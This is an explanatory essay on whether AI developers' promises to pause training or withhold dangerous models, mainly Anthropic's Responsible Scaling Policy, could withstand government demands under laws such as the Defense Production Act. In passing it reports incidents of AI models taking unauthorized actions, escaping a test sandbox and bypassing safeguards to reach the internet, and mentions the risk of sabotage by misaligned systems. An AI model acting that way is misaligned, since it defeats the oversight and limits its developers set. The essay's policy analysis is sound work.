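# Could AI Developers' Promises to Pause Training or Withhold Models Survive Government Compulsion?

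## What have AI developers promised about pausing training or withholding models?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have set their own rules for how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger protection. Some have also promised to stop training a model, or to withhold it from customers, if they cannot provide that protection. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

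Suppose one of these developers finds in testing that its new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer's rules call for safeguards against this, but testers can still get around them after months of work, so the developer withholds the model. A defense ministry then asks for it anyway, arguing that its staff are not terrorists and that a rival state will soon have something comparable. The law decides whether the ministry can compel the developer to hand it over. But the developer would be defending its earlier promise, and the wording of that promise matters a good deal.

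### How the promises work

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous AI capabilities to the safeguards the developer says it will put in place. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it described the underlying principle as one of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as enough biological skill to assist in creating dangerous weapons, then the developer applies stricter safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information). A framework also needs to state what the developer will do if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, because otherwise the developer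 can continue despite missing its own standard.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what more capable models would be like. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models. The ASL-3 deployment safeguards mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise.

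The condition that triggers such a promise has proved hard to establish. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, and the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In the ministry's case, officials could dispute that the model is dangerous at all, and the developer might have no decisive test to cite in response.

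### Halting, withholding and restricting

People often use "pause" for three promises that bind a developer at different moments. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or developing a model until stated safeguards exist. A non-deployment commitment is a promise not to release a model, or not to supply it to some users, until stated safeguards exist. Usage restrictions are contract or policy terms that limit what a customer may do with a model the developer has already supplied.

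What a government would need in order to override a developer's commitment depends on the kind of commitment. If the developer has paused training, there is no finished model to take, and the government would need the developer's engineers to resume work. If the developer has withheld a finished model, the government needs only access to it. If the developer has restricted how a model may be used, the government already has the model, and the dispute is over what it may do with it. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was of this last kind. Anthropic had not paused a training run or withheld a model that the Pentagon wanted, so the dispute is at best indirect evidence of how a commitment to pause or withhold would hold up.

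A developer can also withhold a model from some users but not others. The second version of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect in October 2024, required intensive adversarial testing before any general release, but only access controls and monitoring for "sufficiently trusted users". A ministry could present itself as such a user. A developer that had promised not to release a model to the public might then supply it to the ministry and claim, with some justification, that it had kept its promise.

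### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed in the first RSP to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company kept that language for more than two years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

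According to Williams and Freund, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards in stated circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic limited the clause to an extreme emergency. The second version widened it to cover cases where a rival developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

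Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 as version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore kept a list of things it would do whatever its rivals did, and moved the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone.

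Anthropic also gave more practical supporting reasons. It doubted that any single company could meet the highest security standards, citing a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. It described the political climate as anti-regulatory, so a company that paused could not count on the government to hold its rivals to the same rule. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic also argued that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so triggers a very costly measure or a halt.

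The collective-action argument depends on a prediction about rivals. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers continue, "has not yet arisen", but says it looks likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up its promise before facing that situation. Its reasoning could still be right, and giving notice early is arguably more honest than invoking an escape clause in the middle of a crisis. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came round to roughly that view.

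They also point to a change in Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. People who want Anthropic to stop now need evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas before, people who wanted it to proceed needed evidence that its rivals were careless.

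Anthropic released version 3.1 of its RSP on 2 April 2026. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) said that readers had found some of the language unclear, and that the company could still pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even where the RSP did not call for one, as had been the case under version 3.0. The clarification shows that the rewritten policy was not a promise never to pause, but it does not restore the old commitment, because it allows Anthropic to pause without requiring it to.

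### What Anthropic promises now

By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts its passages on delay in an appendix on competitors, which was already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The passages describe a handful of situations, using a weaker verb for each one than for the last.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
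|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It "will delay" development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | It "will delay" as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
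| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" |
| Any other case | It "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer |

Anthropic's firm promises depend on the term "highly capable", and it has set that bar very high. A model qualifies only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the increase. In the July revision, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would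 otherwise have been.

Anthropic does not define a "significant" lead in months, and the test is whether the company itself believes it has one. That condition may also be hard to meet. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. With gaps that small, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

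Neither of the "will delay" promises in the current RSP would apply to the ministry's request, because a model does not count as "highly capable" merely because it can help a science graduate make a biological weapon. A separate pledge does apply: Anthropic commits, whatever its rivals do, to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones against such weapons. Handing over the model without them would depart from Anthropic's own policy. But the policy does not require a halt in that case, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these commitments.

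Anthropic has nonetheless slowed down several times in 2026. After two incidents came to light in late July, it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

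These are real costs for a company that had just listed its shares, and they are some evidence that it is willing to stop. But Anthropic took these measures at its own discretion and can end them the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the November measures, the chief executive called them first steps that he hoped to formalize over time. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise to stop is the company's most sweeping since February, but it has no threshold or test attached. A more definite statement may follow. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a 19 October roadmap in which Anthropic planned a policy framework on the speed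 of research.

### How firm are the other developers?

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on it. The frameworks share a structure of thresholds and safeguards, but this does not show how firmly Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has promised to halt training or withhold models. A company can borrow the thresholds and then write "may" or "intends to" where Anthropic once wrote "will". Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would take Anthropic's rewrite as a reason to weaken their own promises, particularly on pausing deployment.

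OpenAI's recent conduct and statements provide more evidence. In August 2026 it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Both pauses responded to incidents that had already happened, whereas under an if-then commitment the developer is supposed to stop before it meets the danger.

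On 30 November OpenAI published an essay on keeping people in control of AI, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before progressing past successive capability thresholds. It favoured measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI recommended this to the industry as part of a set of shared standards, so that cautious companies would not fall behind the rest. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are similar. OpenAI went further when it declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and it urged every frontier developer to commit to the same. That declaration concerns systems far beyond those of today, so a ministry asking for a finished model in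 the next year or two could fairly reply that it does not apply.

Of these statements, only Anthropic's two "will delay" clauses commit a developer to stop both training and release under stated conditions, and those conditions may never occur. The pauses developers have carried out were discretionary.

### Who is owed the promise, and who can change it

Anthropic describes the RSP as a voluntary framework. The RSP is addressed to the general public and gives no customer, government or outside reviewer a right to demand a pause. Some laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that this document is weaker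 and contains nothing binding on models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, it would place few binding limits on a model that Anthropic had finished but was withholding.

Under Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a model's risks justify going ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which would presumably include a supply agreement with a ministry. If Anthropic's case for proceeding rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

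The same chief executive and officer can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic put nine versions into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It must publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect, but the policy doesn't require earlier notice. If the board agreed, Anthropic could therefore change the rule that kept the model from the ministry and supply the model on the same day.

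## What do the frameworks say about government orders and requests?

Anthropic would need to change its rules for the ministry only if those rules blocked what the ministry wanted. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic does not say what it would do if a government ordered it to supply a model, remove a safeguard or restart a training run. It makes no exception for national emergencies, and it does not promise to refuse such orders.

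Anthropic's framework does not address government orders, but its rivals' frameworks might. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati developer G42 each wrote their own, and any of them could have copied Anthropic's thresholds and added a clause on such orders. The table therefore covers only Anthropic.

| Question | Anthropic's answer in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| What happens if a government orders or directs the company to act? | Silent. Anthropic deals with regulatory requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate documents |
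| Is there an exception for emergencies or national security? | Silent. National security comes up only as a reason to keep information confidential |
| Must the company notify a government? | Silent on orders and on dangerous models. Anthropic promises only to share its findings on some weapons threats with policymakers |
| Does "deployment" include delivery to a government alone? | No definition. Anthropic writes of "publicly" and "internally" deployed models |
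| Who can waive or amend the rules, and how fast? | No waiver procedure. The board approves amendments proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no minimum notice |

### Where governments do appear

Anthropic mostly writes about governments as regulators. It thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if outside bodies oversaw every frontier developer, deciding who must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. It accepts that national regulation could do this. According to Mathur, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases, and even training or use inside a company, where they judge the risk unacceptable. Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants this power to be easy to use. Nathan Calvin, in complaints relayed by Mowshowitz, objects that a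 draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Anthropic and these critics are discussing a government that wants to stop a developer, whereas the ministry wants the developer to go ahead.

The closest Anthropic comes to a rule for conflicts with the law is a sentence in the RSP's introduction, which states that the company will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that exceed the policy or differ from it. Anthropic seems to have had statutes such as California's SB 53 in mind. A lawyer could perhaps stretch the sentence to cover an order to hand over a model, since that is a legal requirement that differs from the RSP. But the sentence only indicates where Anthropic would address the order, not whether it would comply or keep the safeguard.

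Anthropic's framework mentions national security twice, both times in connection with secrecy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and the protections it has in place. It may redact the public version to comply with national security restrictions, and the outside experts who review some of these reports must keep national security matters confidential. The framework therefore accounts for the state using its legal powers over what Anthropic publishes, but it doesn't address the state's powers over the models themselves.

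In two other places Anthropic treats a government as a possible source of danger. It warns that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could carry out sabotage, and that this risk may one day apply to systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings". At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That phrase does not exempt the United States, but it is part of the non-binding recommendations for the whole industry. At the lower threshold, which the ministry's model has crossed, Anthropic is worried about individuals and relatively small teams.

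A ministry may also want a capability that the RSP doesn't cover. Williams and Freund point out that in version 3.0 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had previously listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic did not explain why, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to result in a catastrophe. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold either, so a ministry's request for a model that can break into foreign networks would not itself trigger any of the policy's safeguards. Anthropic names weapons development among the fields where automated research could upset the global balance of power, but for now it evaluates its models only for automated AI research.

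### Would delivery to a ministry count as deployment?

A promise not to deploy a model protects it from the ministry only if giving it to one government counts as deployment. Anthropic doesn't define "deployment" but uses the word broadly. It refers to AI systems deployed within government, and it gives "deployment partnerships" as an example of the major contracts that the Responsible Scaling Officer must review. In the second version of the RSP, supplying a model to a sufficiently trusted user counted as deployment, with lighter requirements. On this usage, giving the model to the ministry is deployment, so Anthropic's two promises to delay "AI development and deployment" would cover it if their other conditions held.

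The reporting rules are narrower. A Risk Report must cover every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly. It must also cover a model deployed only internally if Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only the risks of sabotage by a misaligned model and of automated research count. A model supplied to a single ministry would be neither public nor internal in the ordinary sense. Even if Anthropic's own staff also used it, its skill with biological weapons would not require Anthropic to include it in the report. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, but a gain in biological skill triggers that analysis only if the model is deployed publicly. Anthropic could report on the ministry's model voluntarily, but it could also supply the model without having to publish an account of what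 the model can do.

The pause that Anthropic announced in November has a similar gap. Scripps News describes it as a pause on the "general release" of new advanced models. Supplying a new model only to the Pentagon would hardly be a general release, so on that wording Anthropic could do it without breaking the pause.

The safeguards that Anthropic has promised to keep also allow exceptions. Its ASL-3 protections include classifier guards, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. But Anthropic's list of these protections also includes access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic can switch off the filter for such a user and still claim to be maintaining ASL-3. In October 2024, it described on its policy updates page how it planned to choose these users, though it called the plans non-binding. It would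 vet potential partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their intended use was, and the vetting would compensate for the weaker filtering.

A democratic country's defense ministry would probably pass a test of trustworthiness. The second criterion is harder to meet, because the ministry might want the model for something Anthropic does not consider beneficial, or might refuse to disclose the purpose. Anthropic would be the judge in either case. How the ministry receives the model also matters. If officials use it on Anthropic's servers, the company can keep its access controls and watch for misuse. If they demand the weights to run on their own classified network, Anthropic would lose most of its ability to monitor the model, and it would be much harder to argue that the ASL-3 protections were still in place.

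### The escape clauses

The escape clauses that Williams and Freund quote from the first two versions of the RSP are triggered by the actions of another developer or hostile actor, not by government demands.

In the first version, Anthropic's example of an "extreme emergency" was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe soon unless stopped. AI also had to be useful for the defense. The ministry's argument in the running example, that a rival state will soon have something comparable, falls well short of this. Officials would have to show that the rival was about to cause a catastrophe and that Anthropic's model would help prevent it. In a war, they might sincerely believe both, and Anthropic might find it hard to disagree because it had already accepted that its models could be needed for defense.

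Williams and Freund do not mention whether Anthropic had to consult a government before using this clause. A duty to consult would have given officials a formal role in deciding whether to loosen the rules that kept the model from them.

The condition was much easier to meet in the second version, because a rival only had to be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be near. The ministry's argument, that the rival state is months away from a model that can help make biological weapons and is not protecting it properly, would meet this condition if true. Anthropic would have needed evidence of the rival's progress and safeguards, and an intelligence service is more likely than a company to have that evidence about a foreign laboratory. So Anthropic might have had to decide whether to lower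 its safeguards for the government based largely on the government's own claims.

Even then, the clause only permitted Anthropic to lower its safeguards, so the company could have agreed with every fact the ministry presented and still declined to lower them. Williams and Freund identify a different weakness. A company whose demanding promise comes with an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its model adds little to the danger, even when that isn't true. Government pressure would strengthen this incentive, since the argument would spare the company a fight with a powerful customer as well as a pause.

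Anthropic also promised that if it used the second clause, it would invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk. The promise made sense against a careless American rival, which US regulators could restrain, but it would help much less against a foreign one. If the US government itself demanded the model, Anthropic would be seeking restraint from the government that was pressing it to lower its safeguards.

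Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its framework, which removed most of the need for an escape clause. It can still justify going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models pose similar risks. If it does so when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Anthropic previously promised to make a significant effort to lobby Washington, but now promises only to report whatever effort it made.

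The third version is firmer than the second in one respect. Under the second, the ministry could have cited a reckless rival as a reason to lower the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic now pledges to keep them whatever its rivals do, so the ministry would do better to ask for an exemption as a trusted user.

The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and they may be closer to taking effect than their wording suggested in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's view changed as it prepared to sell shares. An amended prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November a second amendment stated that Anthropic had determined the threshold was met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day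 earlier, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The first of those promises also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November determination may satisfy that part. A government demand for the model would then conflict with one of the few firm promises left in the RSP if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close and could not yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained.

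Even then, a government might not need an order. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so an intelligence service could end the commitment by showing the company convincing evidence that a foreign laboratory was close behind. Anthropic would still have kept to its policy. The evidence might be selective, and the company would have limited means of checking it.

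### Two readings of the silence

Anthropic may have left governments out of the RSP because it meant the rules to apply to every customer alike. The policy's thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on who the customer is, and the public commitment that opened version 2.2 made no exception for any class of buyers. On this reading, governments get no exception because the text doesn't provide one.

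The difficulty is that Anthropic does treat some users differently, and the biological danger it describes doesn't come mainly from government access. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and employees compromised by a state. It explained that the biological threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one did not significantly affect the risk. Officials could use the same reasoning to argue that giving access to a few dozen vetted scientists at a ministry might not change the risk much either. The best reply is that a ministry can pass a model on, lose it to spies or use it for its own weapons program. The first two are familiar security problems, but the RSP's biological thresholds, which Anthropic built around individuals and teams, don't cover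 the third.

The other explanation, plausible for 2023, is that the drafters did not think of a government order. The emergency they imagined involved a reckless outsider, and by the second version they expected to be asking Washington to regulate. Neither situation is much like one in which the government wants a model sooner than its developer thinks is safe.

That explanation is much less plausible for the current text, because by then Anthropic's staff could hardly have been unaware that a government might make demands of them. By the end of February 2026 the Pentagon had threatened the company in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use models it already had. Anthropic then revised the RSP four times between April and July. Its record of changes lists new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a clearer research threshold, a revised biological threshold and new rules on redaction,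 but nothing about government orders. One innocent explanation is that the dispute concerned usage restrictions, which Anthropic keeps in a separate Usage Policy, so it may have seen no reason to change the RSP.

The first reading fits the words better, since they contain no exception for governments, and the second probably explains how they came to be written. It seems most likely that by July 2026 Anthropic knew about the gap and left it. A company might do so because a clause promising compliance would invite orders, while one promising refusal might provoke a government and could prove impossible to keep. Whatever the motive, Anthropic's leaders would decide how the RSP applied when an order arrived, and little in the text would bind them to comply or refuse.

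### What Anthropic could do when an order arrives

Anthropic would not breach its RSP by refusing a government order to provide a model, because the policy lets it withhold models at any time. But the policy gives the company no legal defense, so whether it could keep refusing would depend on the law the order was based on.

If Anthropic decided to comply, the Responsible Scaling Officer would be the first to judge whether the delivery was consistent with the policy. The officer approves relevant deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This power serves much of the same purpose as a waiver clause would elsewhere, because the officer could conclude that the ministry was a trusted user, or that its access controls adequately replaced the filters, and the company would not need to declare an exception.

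Anthropic could also depart from its safeguards and report the departure later. It promises to keep its practices in line with its last Risk Report, or else to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. It aims to make a strong attempt not to increase the risk significantly through lasting changes, but states no such aim for temporary ones. Because reports are due every three to six months, Anthropic could weaken protections for a ministry on the day of an order and disclose the change as much as six months later. It could redact the details if national security rules required it, though it would have to disclose the redaction and try to give a brief reason, which it warns may be "very high-level". Outside experts must review a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, but Anthropic may withhold from them whatever the law forbids it to share.

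Anthropic has fallen short of its own rules before and disclosed it afterwards. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. At the same time it relaxed the timing rule, lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them without being forced to.

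The most formal route is to amend the policy. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic brought a new version into force every 27 to 43 days. Those revisions were planned, and the company could presumably move faster under an order, since the Trust cannot veto a change. Anthropic has also narrowed a safeguard shortly before having to meet it. The change to its ASL-3 security standard, for which it gave reasons, took effect in the same month that it first activated ASL-3.

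If Anthropic amended the RSP, it would have to publish the new text with a record of the changes. The RSP allows redactions in Risk Reports and in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's list of safety goals, but has no provision for redacting the policy itself. If Anthropic received a secret order, it would therefore find it easier to rely on the officer's interpretation, or to deviate from the policy and report it later, than to change the rule openly. The absence of a public amendment would not prove that Anthropic had kept its safeguards in place for the government.

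An order to resume training would be even easier to obey, because Anthropic's present delays are discretionary. Anthropic would need to reinterpret or amend its framework only if it had stopped training under one of its two promises to delay.

Nothing in the RSP requires Anthropic to tell the public, Congress or another government that it has received an order. More people inside the company might find out, since at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Reports, though before July the policy promised them to all staff with regular clearance. An employee who thought the delivery broke the policy could report it anonymously, and at least one board member would have to receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board, but it only "may" inform the public. Anthropic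 also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but that promise would not protect an employee from the government if they disclosed a classified order.

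## What can the Defense Production Act make a company do?

If the ministry in the running example were the Pentagon, it would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress passed it soon after the Korean War began, when the government needed steel mills and tank factories to put military work first. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use a model it already had.

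The original Act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Since then, a president has been able to use the Act to order a company to supply something it owns, but not to seize it. The remaining titles cover compulsion (Title I), funding (Title III) and general provisions such as information gathering (Title VII).

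All three depend on the definition of "national defense", which Congress has written to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as the armed forces. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the definition to subsidize favored industries. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that a highly capable AI model is unrelated to national defense.

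### Title I: priority, compelled contracts and allocation

The main powers are in section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. Under the priorities power, the president can require a company to perform a contract he considers necessary for national defense before any other. If a cloud provider doesn't have enough chips to serve both the Army and a bank, it has to serve the Army first.

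A company could get around this by never signing the Army's contract, so the president can also require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept it. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, treats these as very different demands. He explains that the government regularly uses the Act to have its orders filled first, including for software and IT services, and that its right to do so is well established. Forcing a company to take on work it doesn't want is largely untested, and lawyers disagree about whether the power extends to things the company doesn't normally sell. Congress also excluded employment contracts, so the government can direct a company under this section but can't make an individual engineer stay and do the work.

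The allocations power lets the president decide how materials, services and facilities are shared out, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires, without relying on a particular contract. Services have been on that list only since 1991, which matters for AI developers because they mostly sell access to their models as a service. The government could also argue that the word "conditions" lets it set the terms on which a company supplies something, as well as decide who receives it.

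Under the Commerce Department's allocation regulations, an official can order a company to set aside capacity for defense orders that have not yet arrived, or limit how much of a material may go to a particular use. An official can also issue a directive requiring a company to do something or refrain from doing it. Because a directive can require a company to stop producing an item, a government could in principle use the allocations power to enforce a halt as well as to force a delivery. Allocation is meant as a fallback for when priority orders would not meet the need or would severely disrupt the economy.

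Congress requires the president to make two findings before he uses these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the defense need cannot be met without dislocating that market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The findings can be brief. In March 2020 President Trump made both in a single sentence of an executive order, for the medical supplies needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators.

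Section 4514 sets another limit, which applies to the running example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials may not use Title I to make a private person assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he has designated, authorizes it. The section limits who can approve such an order but does not ban it. It would probably not help a developer if the Pentagon wanted the same model for an unrelated purpose.

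Presidents usually delegate the Title I powers. Under a 2012 executive order, several departments hold them for their own sectors, such as energy or health, and Commerce holds them for the rest, which would include AI. The president can reassign the powers by signing a new order. In 2020 Trump gave the health secretary the powers over medical supplies, and in September 2026 he let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). The Pentagon doesn't hold the allocations power over AI by default, but that would not protect a developer for long if the president wanted the Pentagon to have it.

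### From rated order to delivery

A rated order is an order placed under the priorities power. A company must accept it unless a listed ground for rejection applies. The rules are in the Department of Commerce's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (15 CFR part 700). Commerce runs the system, keeps the list of qualifying programs, and lets certain other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, rate their own contracts. A contractor that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a company can receive one from another company.

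A rated order has to include the rating, the delivery date, a signature and a statement that the company must follow the regulation. The two ratings are DO and DX. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001) explains that DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Only the defense secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a program for a DX rating.

The company must answer in writing within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the buyer can set a much shorter deadline, as little as six hours if the disaster has already happened. A company that can't deliver by the requested date must offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't cite its commitments to ordinary customers as the reason for the delay. It also can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders.

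Under section 700.13(c), a company that treats its customers alike may reject a rated order in these cases:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item, or provides the service, only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
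- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply when the buyer is the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another rule or order that Commerce has issued under the Act or related laws.

Several of these could matter to a developer that has never sold the model the government wants. But these grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can take them away in a particular case. The company can then ask Commerce for an exception, for example because complying would cause exceptional hardship, and can appeal if Commerce refuses. The company has to keep complying while it waits, unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing.

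Once the company accepts the order, it must rearrange its work to meet the delivery date and tell the buyer promptly if it falls behind. If a shortage or scheduling conflict interferes, either side can ask Commerce to step in. Commerce can then direct the company or its suppliers to do their work in a different sequence.

### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

A willful violation of Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the prison term could worry the executives who signed the refusal. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a judge could impose much larger fines for contempt if the company defied that order.

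Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thinks a developer would most likely comply with an order under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

The Act also protects companies that comply. Under section 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for something they did, or failed to do, because they were complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the earlier example, the bank could not win damages from the cloud provider for putting the Army first. This makes it easier to obey an order that may be unlawful, since refusing risks prosecution.

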